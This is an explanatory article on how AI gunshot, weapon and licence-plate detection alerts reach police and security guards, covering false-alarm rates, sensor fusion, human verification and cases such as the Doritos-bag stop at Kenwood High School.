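# How AI threat assessments affect the use of force by police and security guards

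## How a machine alert reaches an armed officer or guard

Police departments, schools and security firms use software that estimates where danger is. Some programs classify sounds as gunshots, or objects on camera as guns. Others match number plates against lists of wanted cars, forecast crime by block, or rank people by risk of involvement in violence. A threat assessment is an output that marks an event, place or person as possibly dangerous. It becomes an alert when the system sends it to a person at a particular moment so that they can act on it. The evidence only partly establishes whether such outputs make officers and guards more likely to stop, handcuff, aim at or shoot someone.

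Alerts send police to places they would not otherwise have gone, and a small share of those trips end in stops. Courts and officials have also documented cases in which wrong alerts put innocent people at gunpoint. It is much less clear whether an alert makes force more likely once an officer is face to face with someone. Some of the evidence comes from studies of machine outputs in real police work. The rest comes from experiments with human messages, such as a dispatcher's words, or with military tasks. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people in a simulated drone-strike exercise usually reversed their own judgement when a robot randomly disagreed with them. A result like that may not apply to a patrol officer.

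### From sensor to record

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system that SoundThinking sells to cities, includes all the usual steps from sensor to officer. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) describes how it worked there. Acoustic sensors pick up a loud noise, and the system calculates where it came from by comparing the time and angle at which the sound reached each sensor. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, then flags the noise if it resembles gunfire. Some systems also use sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors or databases into one assessment.

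Classifiers typically produce a score, so somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system passes a case on. A low threshold catches more real guns but also produces more false alarms. The share of alerts that are correct (the positive predictive value) depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the threat is present in the cases the system examines. School cameras film an enormous number of phones, umbrellas and snack bags for every gun, so even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms there.

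A person called the verifier then reviews the alert and confirms or cancels it before responders act. For ShotSpotter, the verifier is a company employee who listens to the recording and may add a note that there were several shooters or an automatic weapon. Such a note works as a threat label, which is a word, colour or score that indicates the assessed danger. Other examples are "gun detected" and "high risk". SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* says the alert appears on a police screen less than 60 seconds after the shot, including the time for review.

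Systems that look for visible guns can put more people between the software and the police. In *What is Omnilalert?*, Matthews (2026) described the one that Baltimore County, Maryland, runs on its school cameras. Flags that pass the threshold go first to monitoring staff at the vendor, Omnilert, who filtered out 96% of flagged objects. The rest go to the school system. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's own safety staff validate or cancel each alert and call the police only if they validate it. Other administrators get the same notifications, but only for awareness.

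Verifiers can show automation bias, which means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, including following it when it is wrong. They can also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice that would have improved the decision. Responders can make both errors too.

In Chicago, a police analyst in a district support centre reported the confirmed alert to the city's emergency communications office, which gave it an event number and sent a patrol unit. Department orders gave these dispatches the same priority as a gun crime in progress and cautioned officers that one or more offenders might still be there. That caution is sensible, but information received before arrival can affect what an officer expects, sees and does, an effect researchers call dispatch priming. Officers with the ShotSpotter application on their phones could also drive straight to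 an alert without waiting for a dispatcher to assign them.

The last step is recording the outcome, and nearly every field study depends on these records. Chicago officers were supposed to report an outcome code for each event. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found no code for 8,346 of 50,176 dispatched alerts, about one in six. It also found 1,366 reports of stops that mentioned the system but had an event number matching no alert, and a sample showed that many of these referred to the general volume of alerts in an area. Even complete records would not show whether an unconfirmed alert, where officers arrived and found nothing, was a false alarm or a real shot that left no casing, victim or witness.

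### Events, places and people

Systems that detect gunshots, visible guns or wanted vehicles send alerts that something may be happening now and that someone should respond. Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, reported on an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County that was set off by a teenager holding a bag of chips.

Forecasts about places work more slowly. A program uses past crime records and other data to mark areas where it estimates crime is more likely during a coming shift. SoundThinking sells a tool called ResourceRouter that automatically plans directed patrols. Its output changes where officers spend their time, even though no particular person has done anything to trigger it.

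Some systems assign risk scores to named people. During the 2010s, the Chicago police kept a Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their estimated risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. An officer who looks someone up during a routine stop can see a score of this kind that was calculated months earlier and does not reflect what the person is doing at that moment.

These differences affect what a mistake looks like. A false gunshot alert can send a tense officer to an ordinary street corner. A poor forecast may lead to a month of extra patrols in which no single stop looks unusual, so its effect is visible only when the stops are examined together. An incorrect score can affect the same person in repeated encounters.

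### The steps up to a shooting

People make several escalation decisions between an alert and a shooting, each a choice to move to a more coercive step. A dispatcher sends a patrol, and an officer approaches and then stops someone. The officer may then search or handcuff them, draw a gun, aim it, use physical force or fire. Officers skip or reorder steps, and most encounters end at one of the less coercive ones. Of the 50,176 Chicago alerts, 1,056 (2.1%) led to at least one documented investigatory stop, and officers stopped 1,740 people in all. The Inspector General measured stops and evidence of gun crime, but not force.

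*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how a plate reader's error led police to stop a driver at gunpoint. One night in March 2009, a reader on a San Francisco police car misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of Denise Green's burgundy Lexus. The photograph was too blurred for the officer in the car to check. He had a suspect in custody, so he radioed dispatch the number the machine had read and asked whether the plate was wanted. Dispatch replied that it was, and that it belonged to a gray GMC truck. Sergeant Ja Han Kim, patrolling nearby, heard the radio traffic. When the Lexus passed him, he recognised the first three characters of the plate and did not read the rest. He decided on a "high-risk" stop, in which several officers typically handcuff a suspect at gunpoint, and waited for backup. At least four officers pointed their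 guns at Green, who complied throughout, and Kim handcuffed her while she knelt. He ran her full plate number only after searching her and the car.

The department trained its officers to look at the plate itself and confirm with the system that the number was wanted before they acted on a plate reader's hit. The reader had misread the plate, but the misread number belonged to a wanted vehicle, so the database check came back positive and made the alert look stronger.

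After the Ninth Circuit decided *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the San Francisco Police Department's notice *Ninth Circuit Opinion on Suspected Stolen Vehicle Stops* reminded officers that cause to believe a car is stolen does not by itself justify aiming guns at its driver. Officers also need a reason they can state for thinking that the occupants are armed or otherwise dangerous.

Whether the officers used force on Green depends on how an agency defines it. Use of force means physical coercion by an officer or guard, but agencies disagree about whether handcuffing or pointing a gun qualifies. *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022* (Tapp and Davis, 2024), a US government survey, counted both, along with threats of force, pushing and grabbing. A department that counted only blows, sprays, electroshock weapons and gunshots would record no force in Green's case.

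Police and private guards have different powers when they respond to an alert. In the United States, an officer may stop a person on reasonable suspicion, arrest on probable cause, and use reasonable force to do either. A guard generally has only a private person's power to detain, plus whatever powers the property owner can delegate, such as telling someone to leave. Shops in many states may also briefly hold a suspected thief. Many guards carry no gun, so their main escalation decision is whether to call the police, and in practice they serve as another person verifying the alert.

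Police and guards also differ in training. *State and Local Law Enforcement Training Academies' Training Topics and Instructors, 2022* (Buehler, 2025) reports that basic police training averaged 806 hours, about twenty weeks of full-time work. Firearms took up 73 of those hours, defensive tactics 64 and de-escalation 22, and 89% of academies required field training afterwards. Guards' training depends on state licensing rules and the employer, and is usually far shorter. Guards therefore have less practice in judging an alert, but they also have less authority to act on one, so it is not obvious whether alerts lead to force more often with guards or with police. Nearly all the field research concerns police, so conclusions about guards rest on inference.

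### More encounters, or more force in each

An alert could raise the use of force by creating encounters that would not otherwise have happened. It could also make force more likely within an encounter, because the officer arrives expecting a gun. The two routes combine in a short formula:

expected uses of force = encounters × probability of force per encounter

The national survey gives a feel for how the terms multiply. Tapp and Davis estimated that 1,045,600 people experienced the threat or use of nonfatal force in 2020, out of 53.8 million who had contact with police, or 1.9%. In 2022 it was 748,800 out of 49.2 million, or 1.5%. The number of people who met with force fell by about 28%. A 9% fall in people with contact and a 22% fall in the share who met with force together account for it. (The survey counts people rather than encounters, so someone whom police handcuffed on five occasions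 appears once. It is a near relative of the formula and not an exact fit.)

In a hypothetical city, police have 1,000 encounters a year that begin with a call from the public, and they use force in 10 of them. The city installs a detection system, which adds 1,000 encounters that begin with an alert. Police use force in 4 of those.

| Encounters that began with | Number | Uses of force | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
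| A call from the public | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| An alert | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Either | 2,000 | 14 | 0.7% |

Uses of force have risen by 40%, from 10 to 14, while the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.7%. A study of totals would find that the system increased force, a study of rates would find that policing became gentler, and both calculations would be correct. The lower rate does not help the four additional people subjected to force, but it may be the more useful number for deciding how to train officers.

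Neither figure shows whether alerts change how officers behave. Alert-led encounters might have a low rate because they involve calmer situations than calls do, and officers could still be using more force than they would in the same situations without an alert. The rate would also look lower if the city counted every dispatch as an encounter, including the many on which officers found no one.

Gunshot sensors could increase the number of police stops even if alerts are no more likely than 911 calls to lead to one. Route Fifty's *What cities should know about ShotSpotter technology* (2024) reported that gunshot alerts and 911 calls in Chicago led to stops and arrests at similar levels. The Chicago Inspector General's report cites a 2020 study of St. Louis, by Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn, in which police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% after the city installed the sensors, even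 though 911 calls about shots fell by about 30%. If each response is as likely as before to end in a stop, 80% more responses means roughly 80% more stops from that source. The findings come from different cities and neither is about force, so this calculation shows only that they are compatible.

Police records make it easy to miss cases where an alert leads to force by causing an encounter. Two studies of racial disparity in New York show why, although neither is about alerts. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) treats the city's data as nested groups, in which only some encounters become stops and only some stops involve force, and the records begin at the stop. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) assumes that force cannot happen without a stop. A researcher who compares force per stop in such data cannot tell whether an alert caused the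 stop. Forecasts of where crime will occur raise a related problem. *A Shared Component Point Process Model for Urban Policing* (2023) points out that a neighbourhood may have more force incidents only because more police patrol it.

### How an alert could prevent force

Both terms of the formula can also go down. An accurate plate reader directs officers to one car, whereas a radio description might lead them to stop every dark sedan in the area. An officer who knows in advance that a gun is present can keep a distance, take cover and wait for help, and so may not have to decide in half a second at close range. A verifier who cancels a false alarm in time prevents the encounter.

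SoundThinking argues that officers who receive its alerts arrive better informed and more aware of the situation, and that there is "zero data" behind the claim that the alerts put police on high alert. The "zero data" statement is too strong, because the Chicago Office of Inspector General found evidence that the system had changed how some officers perceived and dealt with people in areas where alerts were frequent. The office did not link this change to the use of force. Even if there were no data on harm, that would not show that the alerts help.

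Some evidence from schools suggests that AI weapon detection can help. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one district's detection system identified six real firearms. Baltimore County officials have also cited cases in which their system helped prevent bad outcomes. Finding a gun early is valuable, but these accounts cover only successes and include no comparison to show what would have happened without the systems.

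Extra time helps only if someone uses it to check the alert. In San Francisco, Sergeant Kim had time to check the plate while he followed Green's car and waited for backup. At one point he was stopped behind the car at a red light, with a clear view of the plate.

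## How often threat alerts are wrong, and what combining sensors changes

The more likely an alert is to be wrong, the more checking it needs. Weapon detector alerts are usually very likely to be wrong, partly because the detectors are poorly engineered and partly because so few of the people they screen carry guns. Adding a second sensor can almost eliminate false alerts if it makes different mistakes from the first, but it doesn't help if both make the same mistakes.

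### From a score to an alarm

A classifier computes a score from a sensor reading, such as a camera frame or a disturbance in a magnetic field. Developers train it on labelled examples until guns tend to score high and harmless objects low, but the scores still overlap. A pistol half under a sleeve may score lower than a black umbrella, so any alert threshold low enough to flag that pistol will also flag the umbrella.

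Lowering the threshold therefore raises both the detection rate, which is the share of real threats that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that do. Improving one without worsening the other requires a better sensor or a better classifier. For example, in the camera system described in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), nearly all detections were correct at thresholds that caught up to about 90% of the weapons in the test images. At lower thresholds, false detections rose quickly.

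Evolv, a company that makes walk-through weapon scanners, lets customers choose the sensitivity. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that in October 2022 one of these scanners at a school missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student there. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate went to 50%. But in San Jose, the share of gunshot alerts that the city confirmed rose from 50% to 81% after the vendor adjusted its sensors, according to Northeastern University's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*. Those percentages leave out any real shots the adjusted sensors missed.

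### Why most alerts about rare threats are wrong

Suppose an excellent detector, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, screens a million people, of whom 1 in 10,000 carries a gun. It flags 95 of the 100 armed people and about 1,000 of the 999,900 unarmed people. About 8.7% of its alerts (95 of about 1,095) are correct.

The same calculation works for any detector. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

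positive predictive value = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The top line is the share of people screened who are both armed and flagged, and the bottom line is the share flagged for any reason. When b is very small, most flags are false alarms unless f is even smaller. About 91% of the same detector's alerts would be correct in a crowd where 1 in 100 people carried a gun, but less than 1% would be correct where 1 in 100,000 did. So no vendor can quote a single positive predictive value that holds at every site.

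The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the alert, the odds that a given person has a gun are 1 to 9,999. The alert multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. The new odds are 950 to 9,999, which is again a probability of 8.7%.

An alert that is wrong more than nine times in ten can still be very informative. This one raises the chance that the person has a gun from 0.01% to 8.7%, a nearly 870-fold increase. An officer would be foolish to ignore it, but the person is still probably unarmed.

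### Cameras

Gun-detecting cameras look for weapons in plain view. Omnilert, which supplies Baltimore County's schools, describes the process in *Comparing the Top AI Weapons Detection Providers*. A neural network trained on real images finds a possible firearm, a classification step separates it from tools, phones and umbrellas, and a person checks the result before the alert goes out with a still image and a short clip. The company claims that this human check significantly reduces false positives. By that count, a chip bag that the software flags and the reviewer rejects does not count as a false positive.

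ZeroEyes, a competitor whose staff also verify detections, advertises more than 1,000 real-world dispatches. This is the number of times the company has acted on a detection, whether or not the detection was correct. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, has said of both ZeroEyes and Evolv that policymakers cannot easily judge such products without complete figures for false alarms and misses.

*Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists several reasons guns are hard to detect in surveillance footage: poor video quality, changing light, the small size of a gun in the frame and its resemblance to other objects. In August 2022 a school district ran its own trial, recorded in EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection*, in which armed officers walked in front of its cameras. One car-park camera produced no detections. The tester thought this understandable for an officer with a rifle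 who appeared at only about 20 pixels per foot, but wanted to know why the system had also missed an officer who had drawn his weapon. A result from one camera on one morning is little evidence about the product in general, but it suggests that a school should test each camera it means to rely on.

Laboratory scores look much better. The detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework* reached a precision (positive predictive value) of 94.3% and a recall (detection rate) of 90.2% on 2,191 images not used in training. Precision depends on the base rate, and all but 444 of the test images, about four in five, contained a weapon. Weapons are far rarer in a school corridor, so the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce a lower precision there.

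Cameras also cannot see into a bag or under a coat, so schools that want to find hidden guns need some other kind of sensor. Landymore reported in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that a survivor of a shooting at a Tennessee high school is suing Omnilert because its system failed to detect the gunman's pistol.

### Wi-Fi detectors and the Hempfield trial

Wi-Fi detection relies on how bodies and objects disturb radio waves. A transmitter sends ordinary Wi-Fi signals across a room or doorway, and a receiver measures how they have changed at many closely spaced frequencies. These measurements are called channel state information. A metal gun under a jacket changes their pattern, and a classifier is trained to recognize the patterns associated with guns.

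A metal handgun alters WiFi signals, but so does a steel water bottle. *Concealed Handgun Detection using WiFi Signals* (2026) addresses this difficulty with a dataset of up to four people moving about indoors, at most one of them with a deactivated metal handgun. The other objects were plastic handguns, which are shaped like the metal one, and metal bottles and phones, which have similar material properties. A busy school entrance is a much harder setting because it has far more people and belongings.

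In December 2025, Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania installed Wi-AI, a detector from the start-up CurvePoint, at five doorways under an agreement that set a fee of $60,000 a year. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said that in laboratory tests the detector had identified concealed weapons with 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate (Reese, 2025, *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*).

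This is a vendor's claim, and Smith did not define either figure. "Accuracy" might mean the share of guns detected, or it might mean the share of all judgements that were right, in which case a system that never raised an alarm would score 99.99% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The 4% might refer to people, to walks through a door or to objects. The most natural reading is that the system catches 95% of guns and flags 4% of unarmed people. Even on that reading, the claim should have worried the school, because 1,000 arriving students would set off about 40 false alarms every morning. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about one alert in 420 would be correct.

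By November 2026 the school had switched the system off. It had repeatedly mistaken binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said the result was "not near 95%". Smith blamed "environmental challenges" and said Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment. The district is getting a refund and says it is open to testing the technology again. The laboratory figures did not carry over to a real school, but neither man gave a count of alarms, so it is unclear how far short the system fell.

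Smith also argued that an officer at a school who learns of a gun only when a student is holding it has to draw too. He told Reese that finding the gun while it is still hidden lets the officer "intervene in a less escalated way". This seems right when the alert is correct, but with around 40 false alarms a morning, most of the officer's interventions would involve students carrying water bottles.

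### Walk-through scanners and the Evolv case

Much more is public about Evolv's Express scanner. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects as people walk through, and the company advertised that people wouldn't have to empty their pockets. New York City has tried it at least twice with published results. Hell Gate's *NYC Has Tried AI Weapons Scanners Before* (2024) obtained data on a seven-month trial at Jacobi Medical Center in the Bronx. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* covered a 30-day police trial in the subway.

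| | Hospital, 2022 | Subway, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 194,000 | 2,749 |
| False alarms | about 43,800 | 118 |
| Guns found (police officers' excluded) | 24 | 0 |
| Knives found | 139 | 12 |
| False alarms as a share of scans | 23% | 4.3% |
| False alarms as a share of alerts | just over 85% | about 91% |

The subway trial produced about one-fifth as many false alerts per scan as the hospital, but a slightly larger share of its alerts were false (91%, compared with 85%). Hell Gate and the police both called their figures false positive rates, but Hell Gate's 85% is a share of alerts and the police's 4.3% is a share of scans. Comparing the two directly would make the subway trial look about twenty times better. The 91% assumes that all 12 knives came from alerts. The police would not say whether any of the knives were illegal, so the share of alerts that found a real threat may be lower.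 Different sensitivity settings could explain the gap per scan, but the hospital's setting is unknown.

The hospital's error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Law enforcement officers, who were presumably carrying their service weapons, set off another 7,027 alarms, 14% of the total. Those alarms were correct if the scanner is meant to detect guns, but false if it is meant to detect threats. Only 295 alarms, about 0.6%, involved anyone else with a gun, a knife or another possible weapon.

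Neither trial could count missed weapons, because staff do not search people who pass through without triggering an alert. Counting misses requires a controlled test. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, ran one with Express and published an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. The security research company IPVM later obtained the unredacted report, which showed that the scanner detected 92% of micro-compact pistols and 53% of knives at one of the highest sensitivity settings. WCNC Charlotte reviewed the same report and found that the scanners caught almost every gun but missed one type on two walk-throughs. If that type was the micro-compact pistol, two misses at a 92% detection rate imply about 25 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 99%. The exercise did not include laptops or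 umbrellas, so it provided little evidence about false alarms in schools.

The center told IPVM that its exercises record observations and do not validate a product. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to the scores, and that publishing such details would help people get weapons past the scanners. That objection has some merit for details about which knives get through, but it is a weak reason to withhold false-alarm rates. Evolv now lists further outside tests, including one by a Department of Homeland Security laboratory in 2025, but only authorised bodies can request that laboratory's report. According to the ACLU, the company also refused to let IPVM buy a scanner to test.

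In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv for deceptive marketing and settled the case at the same time. It alleged that Express had missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarised the complaint as alleging that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity, and that at settings that could, the false positive rate rose as high as 50%. The complaint also alleged that Evolv had promoted the sports-security report as fully independent without disclosing that it had helped design the exercise and remove negative findings.

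A federal court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection or false alarms without competent and reliable evidence, and it let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court has tested the 50% figure. The figure is believable because, according to the hospital's records, its scanners sounded for about a quarter of everyone who walked through.

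### What a second sensor adds

Sensor fusion can make a larger share of alerts correct if the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose a system uses two detectors of the same quality as the one in the worked example and sends an alert only when both go off. Their errors are independent if an unarmed person who sets off one detector is no more likely than any other unarmed person to set off the other, and a gun that one detector misses is no more likely than any other gun to be missed by the other. The likelihood ratios then multiply, so the odds that an alert is correct become 950 × 950 to 9,999, or about 90 to 1, and 98.9% of alerts are correct.

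Now suppose that steel water bottles cause every false alarm, that they always set off both detectors, and that both detectors miss the same guns. The added detector then always agrees with the original one, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the share of correct alerts stays at 8.7%.

| Rule, for a million people of whom 100 are armed | Armed people flagged | Unarmed people flagged | Alerts that are correct |
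|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Both must go off, independent errors | 90 | 1 | 98.9% |
| Both must go off, 1 in 10 false alarms shared | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Both must go off, all errors shared | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Either may go off, independent errors | almost 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% |

Real systems probably fall somewhere in the middle rows. If even one false alarm in ten sets off both detectors, fewer than half of the alerts are correct. Requiring both detectors to agree also misses more guns, about five more here even in the best case. A designer who cannot accept that can send an alert when either detector goes off, which catches nearly every gun but doubles the false alarms.

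Whether a second sensor helps depends on why each one fails. Hempfield had cameras and walk-through metal detectors as well as Wi-AI, the Wi-Fi system. StateScoop reported that Wi-AI searches for metal items, so a metal water bottle could set off both it and a metal detector, and alerts from both would be weak evidence of a weapon. Evolv's scanner would not help much either, because it detects only metallic objects, according to an FTC complaint quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group. Cameras fail for different reasons, which would make them a useful check, but they cannot see a gun in a backpack, so an officer learns almost nothing from the camera if Wi-AI alerts and the camera does not.

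Some methods combine clues that seem separate but come from the same sensor. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) combines a person's posture with the appearance of the object in their hand. Posture may well rule out someone eating chips, but both clues come from one image, so darkness or blur can spoil both. Many camera systems also wait to send an alert until they detect a gun in several frames. This removes momentary glitches but does much less about a chip bag that looks like a gun for three seconds, because the frames all show the same bag.

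The same event can also mislead both a machine and a person. If a firework sets off a gunshot microphone and a neighbour phones 911 about the bang, the dispatcher has two reports of gunfire from one noise. The call is much stronger evidence if the neighbour saw someone holding a gun. The database check in Denise Green's case had the same weakness, since it started from the misread number.

A display that merges everything into one threat label makes these overlaps hard to notice. *Weapon detection with FMR-CNN and YOLOv8 for enhanced crime prevention and security* proposes a system that sets its alert level from the type of weapon, the place and how long the weapon stays in view. Rifles rank above pistols, and the system is more sensitive in places such as airports. Sending more help for a rifle is sensible, but the alert level combines the likelihood that a weapon is present with the harm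 it could do. An officer who gets the top level therefore cannot tell whether the system had a clear view of a rifle or picked up an unclear shape in an airport.

An officer who knows that a Fourth of July alert is based on a microphone and two phone calls can allow for fireworks. An officer who sees only "gunfire, high confidence" can't do that, or tell whether a camera covered the corner and showed nothing, which would be evidence against a shooting, or whether there was no camera there. Listing each sensor's reading beside the combined score would fix this, but it would add reading to a review that vendors advertise as taking seconds.

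## Who checks an alert before anyone responds

Before an alert reaches an armed officer, a person usually checks whether it is real. In Baltimore County's schools, this check stops nearly all the alerts that don't need police. But a cancellation helps only if it reaches everyone who might act on the alert. At Kenwood High School in October 2025, reviewers cancelled a false gun alert within two minutes, and police handcuffed a student at gunpoint 17 minutes later.

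### What the verifier sees and decides

The person who checks an alert from a gun-detecting camera works from pictures. Omnilert's notifications can include video, enlarged images highlighting the suspected weapon and the alert's current status, according to Matthews. Enlarging an image makes a small object easier to see but crops out its surroundings. The video is probably more useful than the enlarged images, because a bag of chips is easier to recognise if you can see someone eating from it.

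Omnilert's reviewers take seconds and the district's staff a minute or two. They also answer different questions. The company's reviewer asks whether the object looks like a gun. The district's safety staff have to decide whether to call the police, which depends on what happens if they are wrong. Let p be the chance that the object is a gun, M the harm of cancelling a real one and F the harm of sending police to a false alarm. Calling the police does less expected harm than cancelling when

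p × M > (1 − p) × F

If a verifier thinks that missing a gun is 99 times as bad as sending police for nothing, they should call the police whenever p, the probability that there is a gun, is above 1%. So a sensible verifier will sometimes send police to something that is probably not a gun. The company's reviewer has even more reason to forward a doubtful image, because a false alarm at that stage normally takes only a minute of the school staff's time. F, the harm of sending police for nothing, also depends on what the police do when they arrive. If they come with guns drawn, the verifier should demand better evidence before calling them.

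Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the Kenwood incident, found that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent to Baltimore County staff had required police. The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, reported the finding and said there had been thousands of alerts since 2023. Omnilert's staff had already removed 96% of flagged objects. By these figures, about 40 of every 1,000 objects the software flags reach the district, and fewer than one requires police.

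This is good evidence that human review prevents police responses. Without review, officers would have gone to schools thousands of times unnecessarily. The evidence does not show that 99% of the alerts were false, since a toy gun or a security officer's pistol might set off a reasonable alert that doesn't need police. It also leaves out any alerts about real guns that reviewers wrongly cancelled.

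### Vendor staff, school staff and police

Vendor staff look at alerts all day and should get good at telling umbrellas from guns. But they don't know the school, and may not know that football practice has just ended or that the drama club owns a prop rifle. The vendor also risks more by missing a gun than by passing a false alarm to a customer.

At Kenwood, Omnilert's reviewer confirmed the false alert. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesman, told The Baltimore Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held" and that most people would still think so. eSecurity Planet's *AI Misfire* reports that Omnilert later maintained that its human verification had worked and that the later handoff had failed. That is a fair defence if the reviewer's job is to pass on anything that looks like a gun, but a poor one if customers understand "verified" to mean that somebody has established that there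 is a gun.

School staff know the campus and can phone someone there. Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in 2023 as well, but sends its alerts only to the security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts." He said he can usually send the principal a picture of the flagged student, ask who it is, and call the parents if the student was playing with a toy weapon. The principal helps identify the student but doesn't have to judge the threat.

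Stoddard said his district had never had a false positive. That is hard to compare with Baltimore County's record, because he may be counting a toy gun as a correct detection and because his district is much smaller. His procedure still looks better, because the person who cancels an alert is on the same team as everyone who received it and so has fewer people to tell.

Unlike someone watching a screen, a guard in the building can walk over and look. If an unarmed guard finds that a student is holding a snack, the matter ends without force. But the guard takes a serious risk if the student does have a gun, so a school could reasonably use this check only for alerts that its reviewers already think are false.

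Police can also check alerts, sometimes from a desk. Baltimore County's police department has a school safety facilitator who reviews alerts alongside the district's staff. But when patrol officers check an alert, they often do so during the response, by stopping the person and searching them for a gun. In those cases, they discover a false alarm only after it has caused harm.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

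Taki Allen, who was 16, was outside the school that evening with three friends, eating Doritos after football practice and waiting for a ride home. Baltimore County Public Schools published this timeline eight days later:

| Time | Event | Minutes since cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review | |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, its safety manager and the police department's facilitator review the alert and cancel it | 0 |
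| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours | 11 |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon" | 17 |

The principal, Kate Smith, did not know that the security office had canceled the alert. According to state investigators, whose account The Baltimore Banner reported, she got the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in another text, which the investigators concluded someone could overlook while zooming in on the student's hand on a phone. Smith also tried to contact safety staff. She noticed the cancellation only after police told her that they had cleared the school grounds.

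According to the students' lawyers, she sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert. That would help explain how the error spread, because a screenshot doesn't update if the alert is later cancelled, as a linked page can. By the time the report reached patrol officers, it described a person with a weapon, with no indication that it came from software or that three people had looked at the picture and rejected it.

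In *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, Simpson (2026) reports the students' account of the stop. They allege that at least six police cars pulled up and that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. Officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and the other three boys' backpacks. They found no weapon. One officer then said, "It's the Omnilert." Another allegedly thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

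If the students' account is right, that officer thought the stop could easily have gone worse. A teenager who sees several armed strangers running at him might well run, and the officers had reason to think one of these teenagers was armed. Nobody fired or struck anyone, so some departments would record no use of force, as with Green's stop in San Francisco.

The police department said its officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time," The Baltimore Banner reported. That may be fair to the officers, but it is harder to accept as a defence of the department. Its own facilitator had helped to cancel the alert 11 minutes before the precinct got the call, and the department did not pass that information to the officers it sent.

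### The inspector general's findings

Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The district intended most such notifications for awareness only, but anyone who receives a picture of an apparent gun can call the police. Suppose each of 15 recipients independently has a 1% chance of missing a cancellation and raising the alarm. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. With three recipients, it would be about 3%. A longer list makes it more likely that somebody sees a real alert when the safety office is busy, but it also means the cancellation has to reach more people.

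The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts and hold training twice a year for its executives and the county police. The office also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The app would help if it shows the cancellation on the same screen as the picture, but it would not help a patrol officer who doesn't have it and hears about the gun by radio. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general found that the district loses control of alert notifications once police are involved.

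Investigators could not establish how well the district had trained its staff. The district said that principals and other administrators had attended in-person training before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. It held few meetings about the alerts and gave no individual training. Even the district's spokeswoman seems to have been unclear about the rules. She first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, but three days after the incident she said that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. It would be unfair to blame the whole failure on the principal for missing a text.

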